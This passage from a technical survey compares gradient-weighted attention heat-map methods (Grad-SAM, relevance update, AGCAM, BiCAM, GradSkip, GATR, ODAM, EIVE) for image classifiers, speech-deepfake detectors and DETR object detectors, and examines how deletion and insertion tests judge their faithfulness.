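### Grad-SAM and the relevance update

The simplest way to include gradients is to compute the products in every head and add them up. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, score token $j$ by

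$$r_j = \frac{1}{LHN}\sum_{l,h,i} A^{lh}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g^{lh}_{ij}\big),$$

where $L$, $H$ and $N$ are the numbers of layers, heads and tokens. (They write the indices in the opposite order. Copying their formula into code that stores attention in the usual layout would score each token by what it takes from the others instead of what it gives.)

Barkan and colleagues drop negative gradients because, in BERT, a language model with 144 attention heads, they found many near-zero attention weights with negative gradients. Added together, these small products could cancel the few large positive ones. Their comparisons support the choice. When they kept only the top-ranked 20% of words in news articles, a classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.921 with Grad-SAM and 0.778 when negative gradients were included. For film reviews,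 with 30% of the words kept, the scores were 0.949 and 0.743. Positive gradients without attention weights scored 0.911 and 0.946, so multiplying by attention added little.

These results show that dropping negative gradients can help find important words, but they don't show why. The negative gradients could be evidence against the class or come from a constant shared by a whole row. A version that subtracted the row average would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

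The relevance update combines the products with the layer-by-layer tracking of rollout. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, start with $R = I$ and go through the layers from the input upwards:

$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R.$$

$\nabla A$ is the matrix of gradients, $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero before averaging. The heat-map is the class token's row of $R$, without the class token's own entry. The same approach extends to cross-attention, where it gives each box of an object detector its own map.

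Suppose the gradient for "fake" in the two-layer network is 0.4 in layer 1 where the mouth attends to the cheek, 0.6 in layer 2 where the class token attends to the mouth, and zero elsewhere. The relevance is then 0.6 for the mouth and $0.6\times0.4 = 0.24$ for the cheek. If the gradient in layer 2 were −0.6, both relevances would be 0, but rollout would still give each region 0.25.

The update doesn't divide the logit into shares, though. The gradient in layer 1 already includes the effect of layer 2, so multiplying the layers counts that effect twice. The heat-map therefore depends on the scale of the logit. Doubling the detector's logit leaves its ranking of images unchanged but doubles both gradients, so the mouth gets 1.2 and the cheek $1.2\times0.8 = 0.96$, which makes the cheek 80% as bright as the mouth instead of 40%. When the products are small, the terms that multiply several layers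 contribute little, and the map approaches a plain sum over layers, read from the class token's row.

Chefer and colleagues tested the update on an ImageNet classifier by removing image patches and tracking accuracy. When the most relevant patches are removed first, accuracy should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. The area was 17.32 for the update, 20.05 for rollout, 23.99 for the last layer's raw attention and 34.06 for Grad-CAM applied to the last layer's attention matrices. When the least relevant patches are removed first, a larger area is better, and the methods ranked in the same order, with areas of 54.61, 53.10, 45.55 and 41.52. The gradients improved on rollout by only a few points.

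The poor result for Grad-CAM matters more for explanations at attention maps, because Grad-CAM used gradients and still did worse than raw attention from the same layer. It averages the gradient into one weight per head, and a constant shared by all the gradients would shift that average. Averaging also loses track of which patch each gradient belongs to. Either effect could explain the result, and the test doesn't separate them.

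*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), by the same three researchers, describes an earlier version of the method that used relevance scores passed back through the network in place of the attention weights in the product. This requires special code for every type of layer. The earlier version scored 17.03 and 54.16 on the ImageNet classifier, so the simpler update performs almost as well.

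### AGCAM, BiCAM and GradSkip

Attention-guided CAM (AGCAM) goes back to summing over layers but changes the attention weights. Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, noticed that the softmax can produce isolated peaks on plain background, which then dominate the heat-map. They instead pass each of the class token's pre-softmax scores through a sigmoid, multiply the result by the positive part of the gradient, and sum over all heads and layers.

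The change softens the peaks, but the result no longer measures how much each patch contributed. A patch with a score of 0 gets a sigmoid weight of 0.5 even if the softmax gave it almost no attention. Adding a constant to all scores in a row also changes the sigmoid weights, although it leaves the softmax output unchanged. Scores of 2, 0.75 and 0.05 produce the attention weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the earlier example. With these scores, AGCAM makes the mouth about 5 times as bright as the cheek. Subtracting 3 from every score makes the mouth nearly 8 times as bright as the cheek, even though the detector behaves identically.

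Leem and Seo argue that the method remains faithful because the softmax derivative is approximately diagonal. With $S_j$ for the softmax weight of patch $j$, each off-diagonal term $-S_jS_m$ is usually much smaller than the diagonal term $S_j(1-S_j)$. But the off-diagonal terms in a row add up to $-S_j(1-S_j)$, so together they are as large in magnitude as the diagonal term. Dropping them ignores that any attention one patch gains must come from the others.

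BiCAM, described by Su and Luo in *What Helps—and What Hurts* (March 2026), keeps the negative evidence. They take the inner product of the class token's output gradient with each value vector, multiply it by the attention weight, and sum over the heads and the last two thirds of the layers. This is the product $A_{ij}g_{ij}$ for the class token's row, except that they halve the scores before the softmax to make the attention more even. Their pictures show supporting patches in red and opposing ones in blue. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the colours swapped when they explained "zebra" instead of "tusker".

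The table shows how the methods did on ImageNet classifiers when the researchers removed patches in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve. Faithfulness is the difference between the two areas.

| Method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| Relevance propagation (2020) | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
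| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

Su and Luo's figures for the three older methods match Leem and Seo's to four decimals, so Su and Luo may not have rerun those methods. BiCAM's advantage over AGCAM comes entirely from the test that removes the least relevant patches first. Negative values should help in this test, because patches that count against the class are removed before those that don't matter. When the most relevant patches are removed first, AGCAM is slightly better. But on photographs with objects of two classes, BiCAM was better in both orders, and its faithfulness was 0.463 against AGCAM's 0.427 on one collection and 0.441 against 0.414 on another.

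Su and Luo chose BiCAM's settings to improve localisation, which lowered faithfulness somewhat. On the first of these collections, using all twelve layers instead of eight raised faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.475 but reduced the overlap with the annotated objects from 0.370 to 0.284. Dividing the scores by 3 instead of 2 raised faithfulness to 0.490 and reduced the overlap to 0.206. With the classifier's actual attention weights, faithfulness was only 0.447. The most exact first-order contributions therefore don't necessarily get the best deletion score. Removing a patch is a large change that alters the attention in every later layer.

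In a two-colour map like BiCAM's, the boundary between red and blue depends on the constant in each row of gradients, so moving a bias from one layer to the next could change the colour of a pale patch.

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, July 2026) describes GradSkip, which uses attention but takes gradients at the layers' outputs instead of at the attention maps. GradSkip weights each head by how strongly the head attends to tokens with large gradients and how concentrated its attention is. Going backwards through the layers, it then splits the relevance between the attention and the residual connection in proportion to $\sum|\nabla O\cdot O|$, computed once for the layer's output and once for the previous layer's output.

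Rollout always gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, so a split that adapts to the image is appealing. Buratti and colleagues intend a layer that leaves its input unchanged to send most of its relevance through the residual connection. But if a layer's output includes the residual, as their description suggests, the two sums are equal for such a layer and the split is still one half.

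On 5,000 ImageNet images, GradSkip scored 0.45 on a test that inserts and deletes pixels, compared with 0.43 for the best rival and 0.29 for a relevance method by Chefer and colleagues. It needed 69 billion operations per heat-map, compared with 1,003 billion for the best rival and 378 billion for the relevance method. Removing the threshold that filters out weak heads lowered GradSkip's score to 0.37, a larger difference than its lead over the best rival. Buratti and colleagues chose the settings on ImageNet's validation images, and the test images came from the same collection. GradSkip's 0.45 can't be compared with BiCAM's 0.38 because the tests differ, and Eshghi and colleagues warn against mixing numbers from different protocols.

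GradSkip would give a forgery detector with a single output the same heat-map for "fake" and for "real". Its formulas use only the absolute value or length of each gradient, so reversing the sign of the logit doesn't change the heat-map. This limitation doesn't show up in ImageNet scores.

All the scores for AGCAM, BiCAM and GradSkip come from image classifiers, so the methods could rank differently on a forgery detector.

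### When the code never exposes the attention matrix

Heat-map software usually reads attention matrices through hooks, small functions that run when part of a network finishes its computation. Chefer and colleagues list needing only a few hooks on the attention modules as an advantage of their method. But a hook can read the matrix only if the code produces it as a separate array.

Fused attention code may never store the full attention map $A$. It computes $O$ from the queries, keys and values by processing the scores in small blocks and discarding each one, which saves time and memory. The backward pass then returns gradients for the queries, keys and values, but none for $A$. The heat-map program may stop with an error. If it instead treats the missing gradients as zeros, $R$ remains the identity matrix and the heat-map is blank. An audit of forgery detectors found a blank relevance map,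 but missing gradients may not have been the cause, because a map is also blank if every relevant product is negative.

One solution is to switch the network to ordinary attention code while computing the explanation. Another is to use the formula for $g_{ij}$, which needs only the value vectors and the gradient at the head's output, and recompute the attention weights from the queries and keys. If the heat-map uses only the class token's row, then with 12 layers, 12 heads and 197 tokens the program needs to store only 28,368 attention weights instead of about 5.6 million.

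Two checks can show whether the recomputed values are right. The weights times the value vectors should reproduce the head's output, and the products $A_{ij}g_{ij}$ in each row should sum to $\langle\partial y/\partial O_i,O_i\rangle$. Frozen networks can cause a similar failure even with ordinary attention code. If neither the image nor any frozen parameter requires a gradient, the software normally doesn't record the operations needed to compute one. Marking the image as requiring a gradient solves this.

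### A speech-deepfake detector without a class token

*What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough comparison of a relevance map with other explanations on a forgery detector. It studies Wav2Vec2-AASIST, in which a pretrained speech transformer passes its output tokens to a separate classifier. The network has no class token, so no single row of $R$ corresponds to the detector's decision.

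Their method, GATR (Gradient Average Transformer Relevancy), computes the relevance update and subtracts the identity matrix, which would otherwise dominate the diagonal. It then takes a weighted average of all the rows and stretches the result to the length of the recording. The weight of row $t$ is the length of that row in the last layer's gradient matrix, after averaging over the heads:

$$W_t = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_h(\nabla A_N)_t\big\rVert_2, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_t W_tR_t}{\sum_t W_t}.$$

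Choosing rows with large gradients seems reasonable but imperfect, because the constant shared by all the gradients in a row also affects the length of that row's gradient vector. A row in which every gradient equals 5 gets a high weight, even though which tokens it attends to makes no difference to the logit. Averaging over the heads first also lets gradients with opposite signs cancel.

Grinberg and colleagues compared GATR with Grad-CAM and with two approximations of Shapley values, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP. They used the evaluation part of ASVspoof 2019, which has fairly clean recordings, and In-The-Wild, which has more realistic sound and newer forgeries. The detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it misclassifies real and fake speech equally often, was 0.2% on ASVspoof 2019 and 10.8% on In-The-Wild.

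In one pair of tests, they replaced between 10% and 90% of each recording with noise, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked moments, and measured the area under the error-rate curve. In the other tests, they multiplied the recording by its heat-map, which makes low-ranked moments quieter, and measured how the detector's confidence and verdict changed. Each cell gives the ASVspoof result, then the In-The-Wild result.

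| Measure | Grad-CAM | GradientSHAP | DeepSHAP | GATR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on highest-ranked (higher is better) | 9.89 / 32.78 | 24.22 / 42.41 | 15.44 / 39.80 | 14.56 / 25.75 |
| Noise on lowest-ranked (lower is better) | 7.14 / 26.48 | 6.72 / 18.16 | 10.64 / 23.28 | 2.22 / 12.74 |
| Average Increase in confidence (higher is better) | 67.54 / 60.33 | 63.21 / 60.67 | 58.89 / 58.96 | 75.29 / 65.44 |
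| Average Drop in confidence (lower is better) | 5.68 / 29.96 | 9.43 / 26.16 | 10.57 / 26.35 | 0.35 / 21.98 |
| Average Gain in confidence (higher is better) | 34.18 / 44.70 | 35.15 / 47.10 | 32.79 / 47.03 | 32.09 / 43.54 |
| Verdict unchanged (higher is better) | 0.945 / 0.736 | 0.959 / 0.669 | 0.882 / 0.541 | 0.998 / 0.938 |

Grinberg and colleagues choose GATR by majority vote across six measures. It wins four of them on both collections but comes last for Average Gain on both. When noise covers the highest-ranked moments, it comes third on ASVspoof and last on In-The-Wild. GATR therefore appears to be good at finding moments the detector can do without and worse at finding those it depends on most. An examiner needs to find the moments the detector depends on most to know which part of a recording revealed it as fake.

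GATR also won on two measures where a heat-map can do well without any information about the detector. A heat-map with the value 1 everywhere would leave the recording unchanged, so the detector's confidence wouldn't drop and its verdict would never change. The comparison includes neither a constant map nor a random one. It also puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. Grinberg and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, before the entire transformer, so its gradients had to pass back through all the transformer's non-linear layers. The results therefore don't show whether attention matrices are a better place to take gradients than feature maps at the same depth.

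Another test used PartialSpoof, whose recordings contain both real and forged stretches. The detector's error rate on it was 6.6%. When the detector classified a recording as fake, GATR, Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP all gave forged stretches more relevance than real ones, while GradientSHAP did the opposite. GATR assigned 44% of its total relevance to forged stretches and DeepSHAP assigned 45%, but 51% of GATR's highest-ranked moments were in forged stretches, compared with 44% of DeepSHAP's.

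These scores are less impressive when compared with those of an uninformative map. The published deviations from average relevance imply that about 41% of the audio is forged, since the deviations for real and forged stretches must cancel when weighted by duration. A uniform map would therefore put about 0.41 of its relevance on forged stretches. GATR ranks moments clearly better than a uniform map would, but its overall distribution of relevance is barely better.

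The choice of explanation method also changed the conclusions about the detector. On ASVspoof, speech mattered more than the pauses and background according to Grad-CAM, but less according to DeepSHAP. GATR ranked non-speech highest for genuine recordings in both collections. For forged recordings, it ranked quiet speech highest on ASVspoof, but on In-The-Wild it ranked loud speech highest and quiet speech lowest. Among the speech sounds, unstressed vowels ranked highest on ASVspoof, while on In-The-Wild all vowels ranked about equally and consonants came last. Grinberg and colleagues conclude that findings from a few recordings, or from one collection, may not hold elsewhere.

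These findings may not hold for other detectors either. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) explained three detectors built on the same pretrained speech model. They used Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The detectors performed similarly but relied on different cues. The one with an AASIST classifier relied mainly on non-speech and background sound, which fits GATR's result for genuine recordings. Another relied on flaws in individual speech sounds, and the third on word boundaries and the integrity of the spectrum. Staněk and colleagues then masked each detector's main cues and found that its performance fell, which is more direct evidence that the detectors use those cues than agreement between heat-maps.

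## Explaining one box in an object detector

Unlike a forgery detector, an object detector makes many predictions per image, and it may draw thirty boxes labelled "person" on a single street scene. A heat-map that highlights all thirty people doesn't explain why the detector drew any one box, or why it put the left edge where it did.

### A score that belongs to one box

The gradient therefore has to start from a number that belongs to a single box. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) uses five such numbers per detection (the logit of the predicted class and the four box coordinates) and produces a separate heat-map for each.

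Even when the gradient is taken from the score of a single box, averaging it over the feature map can highlight other objects. Suppose a row of four cells has a pedestrian at each end, and a feature map that responds to people has the values 3, 0, 0, 3. The score of the left box has a gradient of 0.4 in the first cell and zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages this to a weight of 0.1, so its heat-map is 0.3, 0, 0, 0.3, and the wrong pedestrian is as bright as the right one. Elementwise weighting multiplies each value by the gradient in its own cell, which gives 1.2, 0, 0, 0. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) shows the same failure in photographs, where Grad-CAM highlighted everybody when it was applied to the score of one detected person.

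Coordinates also need a sign convention. FCOS, the convolutional detector that Zhao and Chan mainly used, predicts the distance from a point inside the box to each edge. A positive gradient therefore means a larger box, and after the ReLU the heat-map shows what pushed the edge outwards. If the target is instead the edge's position in the image, the heat-map still shows this for the right and bottom edges, but for the left and top edges it shows what pushed them inwards, because a larger coordinate moves those edges towards the centre of the box.

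In a small study, ten people ranked four versions of these heat-maps. They preferred the one for pushing the edge outwards (average rank 2.06) to a two-colour version (2.39), and liked the one for pulling the edge inwards least (3.01). The study measured how helpful people found the heat-maps and did not test whether they were faithful.

Coordinate heat-maps can explain errors that have nothing to do with the class. FCOS recognised a surfboard correctly but twice misplaced the right edge of its box. The heat-maps for that edge highlighted a person's leg in one case and the sea horizon in the other.

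### Object queries and cross-attention

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, a detector whose architecture keeps the boxes separate. A convolutional network computes feature maps, and a transformer encoder mixes information between their positions. A decoder then starts from a fixed number of learned vectors called object queries, typically 100. Each query produces one prediction, either a class with a box or "no object".

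In each decoder layer, the queries first exchange information through self-attention. Each query then takes a weighted mix of the encoded image positions through cross-attention. For query $q$, the weights $A_{qj}$ sum to one over all positions $j$. Arranged on the image grid, these weights form an attention map specific to that query's prediction. Each head in each layer has its own map.

These maps are sparse in a trained DETR. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020) report in *Deformable DETR* that cross-attention is almost uniform at the start of training and ends up focused on the extremities of the object. That makes sense for a network that has to place the edges of a box, but the class score and the coordinates all come from the same final query vector, so the attention weights are the same whichever output one wants to explain.

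Gradients can show which parts of the image affect each output. Suppose a query gives equal attention to a person's left and right arms. The gradient of the box's left edge may be large at one arm and near zero at the other, with the reverse for the right edge. Zhu and colleagues saw this pattern in their DETR variant when they took gradients at the input pixels. The horizontal position and width depended mostly on the object's left and right boundaries, and the vertical position and height on its top and bottom. The class score also depended on the object's interior.

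### Weighting the cross-attention by its gradient

With $y_q$ for the score of query $q$, the gradient-weighted map averages the positive products of attention and gradient over the $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

$$S_q(j) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\Big(A^{lh}_{qj}\,\frac{\partial y_q}{\partial A^{lh}_{qj}}\Big)^{+}.$$

In *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023) tested this map on SpatialDETR, which predicts three-dimensional boxes from the images of six cameras on a car. They call the map Grad-CAM, but it uses elementwise weighting, unlike the Grad-CAM version that did badly in the tests of Chefer and colleagues.

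They compared it with three raw cross-attention maps, taken from the last of the six decoder layers, the mean of all layers, and the maximum over all layers and heads. The fifth method, gradient rollout, adapts the relevance update of Chefer and colleagues to this decoder. It also tracks the information a query received from other queries through self-attention, which the formula above omits because it uses only the query's own row.

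To test the maps, Beemelmanns and colleagues masked a growing share of the camera pixels, starting with either the brightest or the darkest parts of the heat-map, and measured the detection score on the nuScenes driving dataset. All five methods beat random noise. The maximum of raw attention and the gradient-weighted map did best, followed by the mean of raw attention. The last layer alone and gradient rollout did worse. Beemelmanns and colleagues claim in the abstract that the raw-attention method outperforms the others, but in the detailed results it is level with gradient weighting.

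The last layer's poor result fits what the researchers saw in the pictures. For a single pedestrian, each layer focused on a different part of the body, often the lower torso or the legs, so one layer showed only part of what the detector had used. The researchers suggest that gradient rollout did badly because its rules were designed for networks with an encoder, which SpatialDETR lacks.

The test is poorly suited to judging explanations of single boxes, because the published procedure adds up the maps of all confident detections before masking, and the detection score covers the whole scene. A method that mixed up two pedestrians could therefore score as well as one that told them apart. The test also can't show whether a map explains the predicted class better than it explains the position of the box's left edge.

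Raw attention needs only the forward pass, while the gradient-based methods required "substantially more memory and runtime", although Beemelmanns and colleagues give no measurements. If the ranking holds elsewhere, the gradient uses more memory and runtime without improving results on the removal test. Its benefit would be the ability to explain different outputs of the same query, which nobody measured here.

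### ODAM: gradients at feature maps

ODAM works without attention, so it also applies to convolutional detectors. Zhao and Chan take the gradient of one box's score $y$ at intermediate feature maps $F_k$ and compute

$$\text{heat-map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_k}\Big)\odot F_k\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ blurs the gradient slightly, over a distance that depends on the size of the box. This is a compromise between elementwise weighting and Grad-CAM's average over the entire image.

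The blur can spread one object's gradient onto its neighbours. If the second pedestrian in the four-cell example stood in the cell next to the first, a blur that kept half the gradient and moved a quarter to each side would give the two cells 0.6 and 0.3. The second pedestrian would appear half as bright as the first, although they had no influence on the score.

The main tests used the FCOS detector on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and included only boxes that overlapped the true box by more than 90%. D-RISE, the main competing method, hides random parts of the image with 5,000 masks and checks which masks preserve the detection. In the table, the deletion test removes the pixels that are brightest in the heat map first, and the insertion test adds those pixels first to an empty image.

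| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 92.79 | 92.52 | 73.35 | 72.68 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 36.78 | 36.18 | 43.35 | 50.33 |
| Brightest point inside the true box | 26.7% | 26.6% | 82.6% | 91.9% |
| Share of the heat-map inside the true box | 20.7% | 20.0% | 17.4% | 73.1% |
| Share of the brightness on objects that falls on the wrong ones | 72.7% | 73.2% | 66.3% | 19.5% |

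ODAM is far better than the two Grad-CAM methods on every measure. Its lead over D-RISE is large for localisation and insertion but less than one point for deletion. D-RISE leaves speckles across the background, which lowers the share of its map that falls inside the box even when it ranks the important pixels well.

The localisation scores would be more informative alongside a trivial control, such as a heat-map that fills in the predicted box. Because the predicted boxes nearly match the true ones, more than 90% of this heat-map would fall inside the true box, compared with 73.1% for ODAM, even though it doesn't show how the detector reached its prediction.

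People could use the maps to tell objects apart, though. Zhao and Chan showed users heat-maps for crowded scenes and asked them to draw a box around the person the detector had found. Users picked the correct person in 94.0% of cases with ODAM, 60.7% with D-RISE and 14.2% with Grad-CAM.

An extra training penalty made the detector's heat-maps for different objects more distinct. In crowds, the share of brightness on the wrong people fell from 56.9% to 51.3%. But on COCO the deletion score worsened from 72.68 to 74.45 and the insertion score from 50.33 to 46.66. Zhao and Chan see a trade-off, since a heat-map confined to one object can't show that the detector used the object's surroundings. In one of their examples, FCOS wrongly detected a motorcycle on top of a person, and the heat-map showed that the error came from two real motorcycles parked nearby.

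ODAM is also fast. One map took about 2 milliseconds on FCOS, whereas D-RISE needed about 3 minutes per image. With another detector, Faster R-CNN, the process took 0.21 seconds, including running the detector.

Zhao and Chan also applied ODAM to DETR and compared the heat-maps with the detector's own attention. In the encoder, the attention at a point on a cat or a remote control sometimes spread to the surrounding bed, while ODAM's map for the class score showed less use of this context. In the decoder, the attention marked all the extremities of a zebra, but ODAM's map for the right edge marked mainly its right side. (They call the decoder's maps self-attention, but maps over the image must come from cross-attention, since the decoder's self-attention connects only the queries.)

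They conclude that a highlighted region in an attention map need not have influenced the prediction. The argument is sound, but the comparison consists of a few pictures. ODAM also used gradients from the convolutional network, before the entire transformer. Many non-linear layers separate those feature maps from the output, so ODAM's map could be the wrong one when it disagrees with the attention map.

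### EIVE: cross-attention without gradients

*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, June 2026) argues instead that the forward pass already contains the explanation, because each prediction has its own query and the cross-attention weights record where that query collected image features. The paper criticises gradient methods for relying on procedures outside the detector's own reasoning.

The first part of the argument explains why a query's attention map usually lands on the right object. But raw attention doesn't show whether the collected features raised the class score, lowered it, or affected only the box. The criticism of gradients is also too strong. Computing a gradient takes an extra pass, but the gradient is still a derivative of the detector's own computation.

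To build the map, Xiang and colleagues choose the query with the highest product of class probability and overlap with the target box in the last decoder layer. They follow this query through all six decoder layers and weight each layer based on the same product. Then they compute a weighted arithmetic mean and a weighted geometric mean of the layers' maps, multiply the two, and take the square root.

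The geometric mean suppresses anything that only some layers attended to. With two equally weighted layers, a cell with attention of 0.4 in both keeps the value 0.4. A cell with 0.4 in one and 0.01 in the other drops to 0.063, compared with 0.205 for a plain average. This removes scattered background, but it may also remove evidence that the detector used in just one layer. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that the layers attend to different parts of an object, and the maximum, which keeps every part, did best in their test.

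On Deformable DETR, the share of the heat-map inside the true box was 0.916 with the combination, up from 0.745 with a plain average. The comparison of fusion rules covers only localisation and compactness, so it doesn't show whether the tighter map is more faithful.

The next table compares EIVE on COCO with ODAM and with VPS, which divides the image into 50 regions and runs the detector on altered copies. Conditional DETR and DAB-DETR are close variants of DETR. DINO is another variant and shares only its name with the pretrained DINOv3. Each cell lists the results for ODAM, VPS and EIVE in that order.

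| Detector | Insertion, class score (higher is better) | Deletion, class score (lower is better) | Brightest point in the true box (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.178 / 0.238 / 0.229 | 0.768 / 0.796 / 0.730 | 0.598 / 0.277 / 0.848 |
| Conditional DETR | 0.170 / 0.206 / 0.224 | 0.290 / 0.298 / 0.297 | 0.774 / 0.404 / 0.887 |
| DAB-DETR | 0.045 / 0.061 / 0.055 | 0.174 / 0.174 / 0.180 | 0.683 / 0.345 / 0.905 |
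| Deformable DETR | 0.273 / 0.310 / 0.387 | 0.332 / 0.314 / 0.321 | 0.751 / 0.332 / 0.996 |
| DINO | 0.278 / 0.281 / 0.318 | 0.325 / 0.317 / 0.322 | 0.819 / 0.350 / 0.726 |

EIVE beats ODAM on insertion for all five detectors, but it has the best deletion score of all the tested methods only on DETR. Xiang and colleagues suggest that methods such as VPS do well on deletion because they mark broader areas, including context, so deleting those areas removes more evidence at once. If so, EIVE's compact maps cover enough evidence to restore a detection but leave out some of what the detector uses.

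EIVE took 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object on COCO, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for ODAM and more than a minute for VPS. Its lead over ODAM shrank on the larger street images of Cityscapes, where EIVE took 0.34 seconds and ODAM took 0.45 with DETR as the detector.

Xiang and colleagues did not compare EIVE with gradient-weighted cross-attention. The three gradient-based methods in their comparison (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and ODAM) all used the last stage of the convolutional network. EIVE uses no gradients and draws on a much later part of the detector, and either difference could explain its better scores. A fair test would multiply EIVE's attention maps by their gradients before fusing the layers.

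The tests also included only correct detections. For these, ignoring the class does little harm, because most of what a query attends to probably supports the right answer. It matters more for errors. When DETR labelled a person as a bed, the attention map showed that the query had also attended to a quilt and a pillow. But that map would be the same for "bed" and "person", so it doesn't show which of the attended regions led DETR to choose "bed".

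### Deformable attention

Deformable DETR and DINO lack the complete cross-attention map that a gradient would weight. Ordinary cross-attention compares the query with every image position, but Zhu and colleagues sample only a few points for each query. Each head samples four points on each of four feature grids of different resolution, so eight heads sample 128 points per query in each layer. A linear step computes the points' positions and weights from the query, without comparing it with the image features at those points.

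For an 800 by 1,333 pixel image, the four grids have roughly 22,000 cells. Each sample blends the four nearest cells, so one query uses at most 512 cells per layer. The remaining cells have no weight at all, rather than a weight of zero, so there is no gradient to compute for them. The relevance update and the gradient-weighted formula both require a full row of weights, so neither works here unchanged.

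Xiang and colleagues build a substitute by placing each weight at its sampled position on an empty grid, enlarging the four grids to the size of the image and averaging them. Enlarging a grid increases the area each weight covers without reducing its value. A weight on the coarsest grid therefore covers about 64 times the area of an equal weight on the finest, which makes coarse features look more important than their weights imply.

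The architecture also helps the substitute score well on localisation. Deformable DETR predicts each box relative to a reference point and samples features around that point, which Zhu and colleagues expected to tie the attention closely to the predicted box. With this detector, EIVE's brightest point fell inside the true box for 99.6% of objects, but a dot at the centre of the predicted box might score nearly as well.

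Gradient weighting is still possible at the sampled points. One could multiply each of the 128 weights by its gradient and divide the product among the four cells that the sample blended. The resulting heat-map would separate the class score from the coordinates, which EIVE can't do. It would still omit the query's effect on the score through the positions of the sampling points, because moving a point changes the features that the detector collects even if every weight stays the same.

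## How the faithfulness of a heat-map is tested

EIVE beat ODAM with all five object detectors on the insertion test, but with only three on the deletion test. Such a disagreement can come from the heat-maps or from the tests. The tests change different things, and an uninformative map can pass each one in a different way.

### Deletion, insertion and AOPC

The deletion test replaces pixels with something that should carry no information, such as black, starting with those brightest in the heat-map. The detector runs again after each step until none of the image is left. Its scores form the deletion curve, and the area under this curve is small for a good map. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area under the insertion curve.

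The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises the deletion procedure by the average fall in the score. If $y_0$ is the score of the intact image and $y_k$ the score after $k$ of $L$ deletions,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}(y_0 - y_k),$$

usually averaged over many images. This is $y_0$ minus the average height of the curve, so higher is better. For one image and one detector, AOPC and the average height always rank heat-maps the same way. Across detectors, AOPC favours those with higher starting scores, because they have further to fall.

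The curve for the four-cell detector from the section on the weighted sum is short enough to work out by hand. The detector's "fake" logit is 1, and deleting cells a, b, c and d changes it by −1, 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The table shows the logit after each deletion. Where a heat-map gives several cells the same value, the figures are averages over all the orders in which those cells can be deleted.

| Ranking | Intact | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted | Average | AOPC |
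|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementwise weighting (a, c, d, b) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pooled-gradient weighting, feature maps (a, then the rest) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Pooled-gradient weighting, attention maps (c and d, then a and b) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random order | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The pooled map at the attention layer does no better than chance. It ranks the mouth above the forehead, although the two regions contribute equally, and it doesn't distinguish the cells within either region.

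The elementwise ranking uses the values before the ReLU. After the ReLU, b and d are tied at zero and the average rises to 0.05, so removing the negative values slightly worsens the score of even a correct map. All these scores depend only on the order of the cells, so a map that made c a hundred times fainter than a would score just as well.

Because this detector is linear, the insertion test must agree with the deletion test. In a real network, the two tests run the detector on different damaged images, so their results can disagree. A bad map can also pass the deletion test if the damage itself lowers the score. For example, if none of the training photographs had blacked-out patches, the network's score may drop wherever the patches are.

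### What replaces the deleted pixels

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) varied only what replaced the deleted pixels. They scored more than 15 explanation methods on ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, using 11 replacements, including constant colours, noise and shuffled pixels. They also tested methods on a vision transformer with nine replacements. On both networks, the deletion test ranked the methods differently depending on the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method.

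No ranking of pixels is best under every replacement, as a linear score with two pixels shows. Let $y = 2x_1 + x_2$, with both pixels equal to 1, so the score is 3. If deletion means setting a pixel to zero, deleting $x_1$ first lowers the score to 1, while deleting $x_2$ first lowers it only to 2. The map that ranks $x_1$ first correctly does better on the test. If deletion means adding random noise between 0 and 1, each deleted pixel rises by 0.5 on average. The average score then rises to 4 if $x_1$ is deleted first and to 3.5 if $x_2$ is, so the map that wrongly ranks $x_2$ first does better.

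Picard and colleagues prove the general result for linear models. With zeros, the best ranking depends on each weight times its pixel value, and with added noise it depends on the weights alone. (For noise, their proof puts the largest weight first. Since the noise is positive on average, that order actually gives the largest area and not the smallest, but the two replacements still favour different rankings.)

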